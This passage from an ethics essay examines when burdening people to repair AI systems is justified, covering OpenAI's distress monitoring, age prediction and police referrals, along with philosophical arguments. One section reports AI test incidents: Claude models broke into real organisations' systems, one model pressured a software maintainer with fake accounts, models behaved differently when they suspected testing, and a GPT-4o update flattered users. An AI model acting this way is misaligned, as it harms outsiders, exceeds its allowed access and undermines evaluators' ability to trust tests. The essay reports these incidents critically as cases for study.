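| Avoid harm | Try other reasonable ways of learning first; monitor the risks and protect privacy; be able and willing to change or stop; contain the risks; scale up gradually; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; don't undermine society's resilience |
| Do good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what |
| Respect autonomy | Inform the people involved; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let people influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
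| Be just | Exclude vulnerable people, give them extra protection or make sure they particularly benefit; share risks and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or compensate for it |

Van de Poel requires democratic approval instead of each person's informed consent. It may be impossible to identify everyone a technology will affect, one person's refusal could block something that benefits millions, and nobody can fully inform people about risks that are still unknown. The conditions on influence, withdrawal and justice are meant to stop a majority from sacrificing a minority.

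The lending trial could meet most of these conditions. The bank can tell applicants that they are part of a trial, start with 50 loans and stop if too many people default. It could also compensate defaulters by writing off their debts and leaving their credit records alone. But if borrowers knew this in advance, more of them might default, and the trial would overestimate the default rate. The bank might therefore have to choose between informing people fully and measuring the rate accurately. Smaller loans would limit the harm without this problem, though people who repay £100 might not repay £1,000.

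Predictive policing does much worse. Residents can't opt out of patrols without moving house, and those in the most heavily patrolled district bear most of the burden. Ensign and colleagues found the feedback loop by simulating patrols with old records, so a police force could have looked for it before sending out any officers. The UK's police face searches also fail several conditions, because police chiefs returned to a threshold they knew to be biased while the data protection regulator was unaware of the bias.

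Self-driving cars are a harder case because some of the conditions conflict. Scaling up gradually limits the damage from an unknown fault, but if the cars are already safer than human drivers, each month of delay also means more deaths. Waymo's record meets the condition on benefits well, and federal crash reporting provides some of the monitoring. But after its cars passed stopped school buses in Austin, Waymo refused to pause service around the schools. The children could not withdraw, and their school district had no power to stop the cars. A pause on school-day mornings and afternoons would have protected the children from the known fault while letting Waymo operate and keep learning for the rest of the day.

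## Does safety work on chat assistants have the same problem?

Some safety work on chat assistants has the same problem. A developer can train an assistant to refuse instructions for self-harm without demanding anything more from the people who might ask for them. But to make the assistant respond differently to users who are young or in distress, the developer has to identify which users those are. That requires watching users more closely, including the ones the assistant was failing.

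### Scanning conversations for distress

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT encouraged him and that the company had intentionally weakened its self-harm safeguards, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. That month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that the safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that its training was meant to prevent.

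Some of the fixes placed no new burden on users. OpenAI said its new model, GPT-5, gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. The company was also working with more than 90 doctors on how ChatGPT should respond.

Another part of the safety work required keeping more information about people in distress. A question that looks harmless today may be alarming if the same person talked about suicide last week. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of danger so that ChatGPT can consider them in later chats. In tests that spread the warning signs over several chats, the rate of safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases rose by 39%. OpenAI did not give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 50% to about 70% or from 20% to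 about 28%. OpenAI says it keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

Whether such monitoring is worthwhile depends on what happens to the people it flags. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose software detects 80% of these people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. For every million users, it would flag 1,200 people at risk and 9,985 who are not. If ChatGPT then only answers more carefully and mentions a helpline, the mistakes do little harm. But if a stranger reads the conversation or the police visit, most of the people affected will not have been at risk.

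In August 2025 OpenAI said it would not refer self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. Three weeks later its chief executive announced an exception for minors in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025). If a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the user's parents, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach the parents and harm was imminent.

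This could save a child's life. But the legal scholar Mason Marks warned in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* (2019) that acting on such predictions can lead to violent encounters with police and unnecessary confinement, and may even increase the risk of suicide. Users who fear a police visit may also stop confiding in ChatGPT, which would give the software fewer warning signs to detect. Osano, a privacy software company, asked how OpenAI would decide who was a threat, how it would train its reviewers, and what legal basis it had for showing them users' conversations.

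### Reporting users to the police

OpenAI has gone further with users who may harm others. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, according to police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI's software had flagged the suspect's account the previous June, and that the company banned the account but did not tell the police. The Logic quotes OpenAI as saying it would refer the same account to police under its new rules.

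OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process. Software scans conversations for signs of danger, and trained staff read the flagged ones in context. They investigate the most serious cases further, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user hasn't named a target, a method or a time.

This differs from the earlier cases because the main beneficiaries are potential victims, many of whom may never have used ChatGPT. The burden falls on users, including those who are angry or ill but not dangerous. Whether that burden is justified depends on how often the referrals are right, which OpenAI has not disclosed. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, but did not say how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over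 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

One referral concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved the boy's life. But a court can't judge a conversation fairly from one side of it, particularly if the chatbot encouraged the user.

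Governments can also ask OpenAI for data. OpenAI reported 75 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the second half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* lists 146 in the first half of 2026. Nothing suggests that safety monitoring caused the increase, but the more OpenAI records about a person's distress, the more a government could ask for.

### Guessing who is under 18

OpenAI started rolling out age prediction on 20 January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as account age and the times of day they are active. Users who seem to be minors get extra protections, such as limits on graphic violence and sexual role play. When the company isn't confident about someone's age, it applies the same protections.

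Adults whom the model mistakes for minors can prove their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or a government ID. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days and that OpenAI never receives either. Adults who don't want OpenAI to predict their age can also verify it with Persona, but doing so intrudes on their privacy too. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many adults are bothered less by the extra step than by being misjudged and having to give up more personal details. Altman had conceded that asking for ID compromises adults' privacy but thought the trade-off was worth it.

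The only public error rate for the model comes from a leak. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. With about 100 million underage users a week, that would be 12 million. OpenAI could miss fewer minors by lowering the threshold for flagging a user as underage, but more adults would then have to prove their age. For example, among 1,000 users, 100 of them minors, the model might miss 12 minors and wrongly flag 45 adults. With a lower threshold, it might miss only 4 minors but flag 135 adults. That would protect eight more minors, but 90 more adults would have to either use the restricted version or verify their age with a selfie.

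OpenAI also had a commercial reason to tell adults from minors. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) says the company introduced age prediction as it prepared to allow adult content. A teenager whom the model mistook for an adult could then reach erotic chats as well as the ordinary adult version. In the earlier formula, age prediction would lower e, the error rate, but adult content would raise h, the harm from each error. OpenAI postponed the adult mode indefinitely in March 2026, partly because of technical problems.

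In August, OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). It includes break reminders, help with studying and more alerts to parents, who cannot read their child's conversations. Child safety experts were sceptical and said OpenAI must first prove it can be trusted (Bonifacic, *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

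Common Sense Media, a US group that advises families on technology, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Fowler (2026) reports the results for the group in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from adult accounts and hinted that they were teenagers, for example by mentioning puberty and middle-school homework. Eventually they said repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but the accounts remained in the adult version.

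On accounts registered to teenagers, ChatGPT refused sexual role play and more often encouraged users to talk to a trusted adult. But among prompts that clinicians thought called for a crisis service, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. Referrals to a medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%.

The alerts to parents also failed in most of the tests. Testers with new accounts talked about self-harm for up to an hour without triggering one. The group received four alerts, each on an account with several weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. OpenAI later said that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account, but the group had also seen failures after that delay. Four alerts are weak evidence, but they suggest that the software helps a child least in a first crisis, before it has a long record of the child's distress.

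Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until it can show that the protections work. Teenagers would lose a useful study aid, and OpenAI would still have to check ages to keep them out. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who advises the group, also says teenagers are especially sensitive to chatbots that talk as if they had feelings. OpenAI could fix this without monitoring users by training ChatGPT not to talk that way to anyone.

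OpenAI has instead increased its checks. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that age prediction now keeps checking new signals and can move a user into the teen version at any time. In late October OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that it may temporarily suspend users after several such chats. OpenAI promised a safety report in early 2027 but, as Rijo notes, did not commit to including error rates for age prediction. Without those rates, nobody outside the company can tell whether the extra monitoring protects enough teenagers to justify it.

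### Learning from users after release

Through monitoring, OpenAI also learns how its models fail, which is part of its argument for releasing them gradually. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) says that testing can't predict every way people will use or abuse a model, so learning from real use is essential to making models safer. The company also said it expected to improve age prediction by learning from the rollout.

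The argument is strongest for rare failures. If a failure happens in a fraction p of conversations, a developer needs about 3/p test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a failure in one conversation in 100,000, that is about 300,000 tests. If the developer misses the failure and releases the model to users who have 100 million conversations a week, it will happen about 1,000 times in the first week. If the developer first uses the model in only 1% of those conversations, it will happen about 10 times that week, which may be enough for someone to notice and fix it.

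But a developer who knows which conversations to test needs far fewer tests. If the same failure happens only in long conversations with people in distress, and these make up one conversation in 1,000, then it happens in one in 100 of them. About 300 simulated conversations of this kind would probably reveal it, without exposing any real person to it.

OpenAI's record gives the argument mixed support. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's review, says the update had done well in automated tests and in a small trial with users. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It withdrew the update within days, after wide release had made the problem obvious.

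Release revealed a failure that tests had missed, but the small trial had missed it too because its users liked the flattery. Gradual release protects people only if the early users, or someone watching them, can recognise the harm. It also can't justify ignoring the expert testers, who had noticed something wrong before anyone else was exposed.

Developers had an even earlier warning about long conversations. In February 2023 Microsoft found that its Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, could behave strangely in sessions of 15 or more questions, and limited each session to five. That failure concerned the chatbot's tone, not its suicide safeguards, but it gave developers a reason to test those safeguards in long conversations more than two years before OpenAI described how they weakened.

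Critics also object that users never agreed to be test subjects. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contain sensitive personal information. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the European Union's highest court ruled in 2025 that the company collecting the data must inform users.

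ChatGPT users can change a setting to stop OpenAI from using their conversations to improve its models, but they can still be among the first to encounter a new failure. They can also stop using ChatGPT, which is easier than escaping police patrols and partly meets van de Poel's condition that people can withdraw from an experiment. But someone who has come to rely on it in a crisis may be the least able to stop.

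### Safety tests that reached outsiders

Testing models before release can protect users from harm, but in 2026 some tests affected people who were neither users nor volunteers. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal their actions. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

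The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July. According to its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had run the test with internet access and without the model's cyber safeguards. It says no harm resulted.

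The institute later replayed the scenario. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person unconnected to the test, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they might behave worse when they believe a situation is real.

These incidents fit the pattern only partly. The models had not been failing the outsiders, who had no more to gain from the tests than anyone else. Unlike the volunteers who breathe thin air to test oximeters, they had not agreed to take part. But their involvement was unnecessary, because the tests needed only a realistic imitation of a target. Testers can prevent most such incidents by checking that a model has no route to the internet, which takes some effort and may make the tests less realistic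 but requires nothing from outsiders. Giving up the tests would be worse, because a model that attacks strangers during a test might also do so after release.

### Fitting a model to each community's values

Better testing can show whether a model does what its developer wants, but not whether anyone should want that. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong et al., 2026), the sequel to the mulching satire, is about this problem. It targets *pluralistic alignment*, which tries to make language models reflect many people's differing values instead of one supposed consensus.

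In the satire, a company called ValueMulch sells a language model that chooses whom to turn into slurry according to each community's values. Customers can pick a ready-made moral code, such as "Dignity-First Mulching", or upload their own. The company tests the model in 32 communities by comparing the share of each group the model selects with the share the community would prefer. The company treats a smaller difference as better alignment.

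This measure has the same flaw as the fairness measures in the first satire, because it leaves out how many people die. If a community wants to mulch 8% of its immigrants and the model selects 5%, the company can improve the score only by having more immigrants killed. One satisfied resident says, "At least we get a say in how the AI decides to kill". People can avoid selection by paying a monthly fee or reaching a minimum "Social Utility Score".

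The company lets its customers choose everything except whether to mulch. It doesn't want a model that reflects a community's opposition to mulching, and it dismisses refusal to use the technology as "out of scope". Hong and colleagues' serious point is that treating values as a technical problem can distract from the question of whether a system should exist. They claim that a technical approach to values may not be enough if it allows a system to do harm, and say in a footnote that they don't mean all alignment practices are evil.

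Researchers on pluralistic alignment can reply that most of them don't propose to satisfy every preference. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three aims. A model can present the range of reasonable answers to a question, adopt a particular perspective when asked, or give answers in the same proportions as a given population. The satire mostly mocks the second and third. A model with the first aim would not have to offer mulching as a reasonable answer just because a community favoured it.

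Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, offer a fuller answer, although they don't set out to answer the satire. They criticise the common practice of combining several values into one score:

**R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …**

Each r is the score for one value, such as helpfulness or safety, and each w is its weight. A high score on one value can make up for a very low score on another. Suppose a mulching plan scores 0.95 for matching the community's wishes and 0.15 for safety, while a refusal scores 0.30 and 0.70. With equal weights, the plan wins by 0.55 to 0.50. Bao and colleagues would instead apply firm limits on matters such as safety, legality and privacy before weighing anything else. A minimum safety score of 0.5 would rule out the plan regardless of its other scores.

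They also want models to recognise when people with a legitimate stake disagree, and to pass unresolved cases to accountable human institutions. Their definition of a legitimate stake covers anyone whose welfare or rights a decision materially affects, which would include the people selected for mulching. In a small trial of four models on 91 difficult prompts, only 13.7% of responses fully handled the conflict, disagreement or missing information in the prompt.

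This reply answers much of the satire, but someone still has to set the limits and choose the institution. ValueMulch also has a written constitution and an appeals process, but the company controls both. The reply therefore works only if people outside the company can reject the product entirely.

OpenAI's planned adult mode shows the difference. Better age prediction could keep more teenagers out, but the company's wellbeing advisers objected to the product itself. The Decoder reports that they opposed it unanimously in January 2026, partly because they thought AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot. OpenAI told them it planned to go ahead anyway. After postponing the launch in March, it said adult mode was still coming.

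## When is it right to burden people in order to repair a system that fails them?

Stricter age checks on ChatGPT burden adults to protect teenagers. Many repairs that increase harm instead burden some members of the affected group to help others in it. People who agree on all the facts about such a repair can still disagree about whether it is right, because they hold different moral premises.

### Adding up burdens and benefits

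The simplest argument is that a repair is right if the group gains more from it than it loses. The argument has three premises:

1. We can compare a burden on one person with a benefit to another, and add them up.
2. The right choice is the one with the best total for the group.
3. This repair prevents more harm to the group than it causes.

The earlier formula for total harm can help establish the third premise, but it assumes the first. In the formula, a unit of harm that some user avoids offsets a unit of harm to a volunteer.

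Google's face scans in Atlanta show how adding up harms and benefits can go wrong. Suppose contractors deceive 500 homeless people and do 20 units of harm to each, or 10,000 in total. A million dark-skinned phone owners are each spared 0.05 units of annoyance from typing a code, or 50,000 in total. The group comes out 40,000 units ahead, so if only the total matters, the deception was right. But the people who were harmed and the people who benefited are different people who happen to have a similar skin tone. The philosopher John Rawls objected in 1971 that adding up gains and losses in this way treats many people as if they were one. I can sensibly accept a painful treatment now to be healthier later, but it's different if the treatment makes someone else healthier.

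Developers often make the same assumption without noticing. *Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022) surveys critiques of fairness research and reports that predictive models generally treat social welfare as a sum of individual gains and losses. They also tend to count a mistake, such as refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it, as equally bad no matter who suffers it.

One response is to give more weight to harm that falls on people who are already badly off. In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson (2021) thinks most people would accept giving them some priority. In the Atlanta example, harm to the homeless people would have to count more than five times as much to change the answer. With ten million phone owners, it would have to count more than fifty times as much, so whatever fixed weight the harm is given,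 enough tiny benefits can outweigh it.

Some philosophers therefore compare what each individual gains or loses before they add anything up. On this view, the number of phone owners doesn't matter, because none of them gains anything close to what a deceived person loses. The oximeter tests pass this check easily, because a volunteer gives up part of a day and takes a small risk, while a patient whose low oxygen goes unnoticed may die.

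The objection about different people is also weaker where group members' lives are closely connected. Eidelson points out that, because of segregated neighbourhoods and social networks, a bad outcome for one Black American can reduce the opportunities of others. A repair that keeps a parent alive may then help many people besides the patient, while a repair that makes a phone unlock faster will not.

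### Using people as a means

Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat a person merely as a means to someone else's ends. Applied to repairs, the argument is that collecting data, labelling it and testing on people all use people for the benefit of others, which is wrong unless they freely agree, however large the benefit. The word "merely" is important because people can use each other without doing wrong. Bus passengers, for example, use the driver to get to work, but the driver has agreed to it and earns a wage.

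Such an agreement requires that people know what they are agreeing to and can afford to refuse. Many of the content moderators described earlier learned what the job was only during training. By then, those who had turned down other work to take it were less free to refuse than at the start. An honest advertisement would have answered this part of the objection at almost no cost.

Even a moderator who knows exactly what the job involves, takes it willingly and is better off with it may get too little of the value the work creates. If a company can fill a job only with people who have no other way to feed their families, it is probably taking advantage of their poverty. A reasonable remedy is to raise the pay and shorten the hours until people with other options would also accept the job.

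Poverty alone doesn't make consent worthless. Poor people can understand an offer and judge that it is worth taking, and a rule against recruiting them would remove one of their few options. If large payments tempt people to ignore serious risks, as critics of paid medical trials worry, researchers should reduce the risks rather than the payments.

Dependence undermines consent more than poverty does. The Zimbabwean farmworkers gave the government their data because they needed food aid. A stranger who offers a hungry person money for a photograph adds an option, while an official who makes food conditional on the photograph removes the option of getting the food without giving one. Explaining the purpose more clearly or paying for the photograph wouldn't fix this, because the farmworkers could consent freely only if they would get the food either way.

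### Compounding an earlier injustice

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) argues that an earlier wrong affects how everyone else should treat its victim. One of her examples is a life insurer setting a price for Amy, whose partner has abused her. Victims of abuse are more likely to die in the coming year, so an accurate price would be higher than average. The insurer had no part in the abuse, but charging Amy more would make the abuse cost her money as well.

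Her argument runs as follows:

1. Someone compounds an injustice by taking it, or its direct effects, as a reason for doing something that makes the harm to the victim worse.
2. The fact that an action would compound an injustice is a moral reason against it.
3. Charging Amy more would compound the abuse, so the insurer has a moral reason not to do it.

Other reasons can outweigh this one. Hellman thinks it is strong enough in Amy's case. She accepts, though, that the law may need to bind all insurers, because an insurer that acted alone could lose customers to the others.

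The pulse oximeter is a good test of the argument because companies calibrated it mostly on light-skinned people. In *Bringing Power In*, Parthasarathy and Katzman treat the long failure to correct its errors as neglect. Laboratories now look for dark-skinned volunteers because earlier tests included so few. To address the effects of that earlier wrong, they are asking some of the people it harmed to breathe low-oxygen air.

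Whether this compounds the wrong depends on how the laboratory treats the volunteers. A volunteer who understands the test and thinks $200 is worth the discomfort is no worse off for taking part, so the harm of the original neglect hasn't grown. A misled or unpaid volunteer would be worse off. Leaving the oximeter as it is compounds the neglect much more clearly, because a hospital may then send a patient home based on a reading that is too high. Hellman similarly holds that if Black faces are missing from face recognition training data because of injustice, reducing the resulting errors helps to avoid compounding that injustice. She doesn't discuss how developers should obtain the faces.

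Making a system more accurate isn't always enough to repair it. Hellman distinguishes data that is wrong because of an injustice from data that correctly records the injustice's effects. Police face searches can involve both. Better software may stop confusing Black women with one another, but if unjust policing put too many Black people's photographs in the database, even a correct match can extend the effects of that policing. This is one reason among others to consider before acting on a match, and it would usually be too weak to justify not arresting someone for a serious assault.

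Eidelson doubts that the history of a disadvantage matters in this way. He imagines a shop that opens wherever it finds unmet demand, and so opens next to a competitor struggling after a robbery. In his view, the shop owes the competitor nothing special. He offers other explanations for the wrong in Hellman's examples, such as that the insurer adds to the burdens of someone already badly off, or seems to accept the abuse by profiting from it. Hellman has replied that their intuitions may simply differ.

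Their disagreement affects whom a laboratory should recruit. If history matters, the laboratory should be careful with anyone the earlier neglect harmed, including a well-paid, dark-skinned surgeon. If present hardship matters more, the surgeon is an ideal volunteer and a homeless person is a poor choice, whatever their skin tone. A former worker said the recruiters in Atlanta sought out Black homeless people. If so, they did badly by either standard.

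Even a justified request can leave the volunteer with a complaint. *Objectionable Obligations*, by the philosopher Sophia Moreau, is about duties that bind people but are tainted by injustice. The surgeon may be right both to feel that she ought to volunteer, because so few others can, and to resent that the companies' neglect has left it to her. Her complaint is a reason for the companies to pay her well and do most of the work themselves, but cancelling the test would only prolong the neglect.

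### Predatory inclusion

For decades, American lenders and the federal government shut most Black people out of ordinary mortgages. In her 2019 book *Race for Profit*, the historian Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor calls what followed *predatory inclusion*, which she defines as giving Black homebuyers access to ordinary mortgages and property sales "on more expensive and comparatively unequal terms" (quoted in a review in *Society and Space*).

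From 1968, the government insured unregulated mortgage banks against losses on loans to people the market had excluded, according to the African American Intellectual History Society's *Redlining, Predatory Inclusion, and Housing Segregation*. The banks therefore had little reason to care whether a house was sound or its buyer could keep up the payments. The society's *The American Dream and the Urban Crisis* says vulnerable buyers bore most of the risk. The New Republic's *A Dream of Homeownership, Undermined* describes how Annie Jeminson bought a house in Detroit in 1971 that the government had approved for mortgage insurance. On moving day, water was running down the walls, rats were in the basement, and the house had no furnace.

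Not every product aimed at a neglected group is predatory. The sociologist Raphaël Charron-Chénier (2020), in *Predatory Inclusion in Consumer Credit*, studied payday loans and set out conditions that make the term more precise:

- Earlier exclusion has kept the group from a good or service.
- A new provider offers a close substitute and presents it as access to something valuable.
- The provider targets the excluded group, directly or through something like location.
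- The terms put the long-term benefit of access at risk.

The last condition matters most, because a company that sells a good product to neglected people at a fair price could easily meet the others. Writers disagree about how bad the terms must be. Seamster and Charron-Chénier, in *Predatory Inclusion and Education Debt*, require only that exploitative terms limit or eliminate the long-term benefit. The Regulatory Review's *Predatory Inclusion and Targeting Without Protection* (2025) uses "predatory inclusion" for services that leave people worse off than before. A student who pays too much for a useful degree might count as a victim only under the first definition. The second definition is better for deciding whether a repair should go ahead at all, while the first can show that its terms need to change.

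The hypothetical bank that lends to people without credit histories meets the first three conditions, because it had refused them all, now offers them loans, and picks them deliberately. Whether the trial is predatory depends on the terms. If the bank charges its usual rate and writes off the debts of the 49 or so people who default, the group probably gains. If it charges a much higher rate and sends in debt collectors, the group may be worse off even though most borrowers repay. Eidelson gives a similar example in which a lender relaxes its rules to include more Black applicants, but many of the new borrowers lose their homes. The old rules might then have been better for Black people, even though they produced a greater racial disparity in lending.

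It is a warning sign when an institution doesn't bear the losses from its own decisions. The bank loses £600 on each default, so it has a reason to avoid lending to people who can't repay. If the government covered those losses, the bank could profit even if most borrowers defaulted, much as American mortgage banks could after 1968.

In *How do we want to be recognized?*, Djanegara applies the idea to face recognition and asks whether researchers should collect more data on heavily surveilled people to build tools that can surveil them further. The worry is reasonable, but the term doesn't fit police searches very well. Nobody offers people in a custody database a service, so they aren't being cheated in a bargain. They may still be worse off, and critics can object to that directly.

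### Levelling down

Someone worried about these burdens may want to refuse the repair or withdraw the system. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn about withdrawal when they criticise levelling down, which makes groups more equal without making anyone better off. They discuss Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its public swimming pools instead of integrating them after a court ruled against segregation in the city's public facilities in the 1960s. The closure made access equal by leaving both Black and white residents without public pools.

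The skin cancer software described earlier raises the same problem. In this invented example, doctors examine 100 patients with cancer for each skin tone.

| Cancers found per 100 | Light skin | Dark skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| With the unrepaired software | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| With the repaired software | 82 | 75 | 7 |

Withdrawing the unrepaired software would halve the gap, but doctors would then miss 20 more cancers in light-skinned patients and 5 more in dark-skinned ones. A regulator who looked only at the gap would prefer withdrawal, even though it would leave the dark-skinned patients the regulator meant to protect worse off.

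Refusing the repair can do more damage than withdrawing the software. Suppose a hospital decides that dark-skinned people have suffered enough from medical research and declines to ask them for photographs. It spares a few hundred people a small burden, but for every 100 dark-skinned patients, it misses 25 cancers that the repaired software would have found. Patients who might gladly have given a photograph go undiagnosed. Respecting these patients requires asking them and accepting a refusal, rather than refusing on their behalf.

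The objection to levelling down applies only when the system helps people. If the unrepaired software wrongly reassured doctors, so that they found only 40 cancers in dark-skinned patients instead of the 45 they would find without it, withdrawing it for those patients would help them. Similarly, ending a police face search isn't levelling down if people gain by no longer being subject to it. The answer also changes when applicants compete for a fixed number of jobs, because a hiring system that stops favouring one group makes that group worse off but gives the jobs it loses to others.

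### Reforms that entrench a system and reforms that shrink it

In 1964 the philosopher André Gorz distinguished ordinary reforms, which leave a system's power intact, from "non-reformist reforms", which weaken it. Campaigners against prisons have since made the distinction central to their work. Their argument applies to AI systems that do more harm than good even when accurate. If a repair makes such a system cheaper, more respectable or harder to remove, the harm the system does in the extra years it stays in use counts against the repair.

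Weinberg gives an example from American courts, which use software to score how likely defendants are to reoffend. Researchers have tried to make the scores fairer. Critics would rather reduce the number of people in prison, for example by abolishing cash bail and mandatory minimum sentences. Weinberg also describes how American activists challenged insurers for sorting people by risk. The industry presented fairness as a technical matter of accurate prediction, which drew attention away from whether insurers should sort people at all.

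A repair can also weaken the case for a ban. Parthasarathy and Katzman observe that governments often justify bans on face recognition by citing its inaccuracy. A city that bans the software for this reason has a weaker argument for keeping the ban once a vendor offers a more accurate version, even if residents mainly objected to the surveillance.

Repairs to the UK's police face searches differ in whether they entrench the system. The new algorithm may entrench it by strengthening the case for identity checks in the street. Deleting the custody images that police hold unlawfully would shrink the system and prevent false matches. Raising the threshold briefly reduced the bias and gave police fewer leads. Someone who wants to end the searches could therefore support the last two repairs.

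The obvious reply is that people harmed today can't wait for abolition. A campaign that succeeds years later does nothing for someone like Nijeer Parks, whom police have already arrested over a false match. The strength of this reply depends on how much longer the repair keeps the system in use. Suppose a system does 100 units of net harm a year, 40 of them through errors, and campaigners could end it in five years, after it had done 500 units of harm. A repair that removes 30 units a year leaves 70, so the total reaches 500 after about seven years and two months. The repair therefore does the group more harm than good if it delays abolition by more than about two years and two months. If the campaign would have failed anyway, the repair helps however long the system lasts.

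Nobody can measure such a delay in advance, and a victory may not last. Djanegara describes how a coalition of Black youth, sex workers, musicians and a Jewish group won a ban on face recognition in New Orleans. In 2022, about a year and a half after passing the ban, the city council let police use the technology again to investigate violent crime.

### Who may speak for a group whose members disagree?

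All these arguments are about what is good for the group, but its members may want different things, as Hassein and Xiang do about face recognition. People can decide whether to give their own data, but that doesn't settle whether anyone should build the system, because it will also affect members who refused, as with software trained on the transition videos. Yet if every member had a veto, one refusal could deny thousands of patients a better oximeter.

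A vote within the group is only a partial solution. Suppose 70% of the people who post in Quechua want better moderation because they are tired of abuse, and 30% oppose it because they use the language to criticise the government without being noticed. The majority would get a more pleasant website, but some of the minority might go to prison. Counting votes gives these stakes equal weight, as adding up benefits did in the Atlanta example.

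Some groups have institutions that can speak for them. In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood to university researchers for what they understood was a diabetes study. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestry. In 2010, Arizona State University agreed to return the blood and pay 41 members a total of $700,000. The tribe has an elected council, so future researchers know whom to ask. Black Americans, trans people and the millions of Quechua speakers in several countries have no such body, and a company can usually find someone in a large group who agrees with it.

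Consultation is a weak substitute if the company keeps all the power. Parthasarathy and Katzman say that researchers sometimes ask marginalised people for their views but give them no real influence, which alienates them further. They prefer the example of Pittsburgh, where computer scientists attended meetings of residents worried about pollution from a factory. The researchers built an air quality monitor with the residents and changed it based on their comments. Residents used the evidence to get federal regulators to review the factory, and its owner announced later that year that it would close. But these residents already agreed on what they wanted, and working together on a design is much harder for people who disagree about whether the system should exist.

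The New Orleans coalition had another way to claim support. Its member groups had very different interests, so their agreement is better evidence than one organisation's word. It still can't show what most residents wanted, and victims of violent crime may have disagreed.

### Where the arguments agree and where they conflict

None of these arguments supports deceiving homeless people to get scans that a company could have got honestly for a little more money. The honest method does less harm for the same benefit, so even someone who only compares total harm and benefit should prefer it. The arguments also all allow testing oximeters on informed, well-paid volunteers, as long as patients like them can get the improved device. Oximeters help the people they are used on, so there is no reason to want them abolished.

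They give opposite answers in harder cases:

| Case | Argument in favour | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformed, badly paid moderators read abuse in African languages | Millions of users are safer | The company uses the moderators merely as a means |
| Police adopt a more accurate face search | Fewer people suffer a false match now | The repair entrenches the system and may compound unjust policing |
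| A hospital withdraws software that finds more cancers on light skin than on dark | The gap between the groups shrinks | Levelling down leaves both groups with more missed cancers |
| Trans people freely agree to let researchers use their transition videos | Nobody in the videos is merely a means | Many other trans people become easier to trace |

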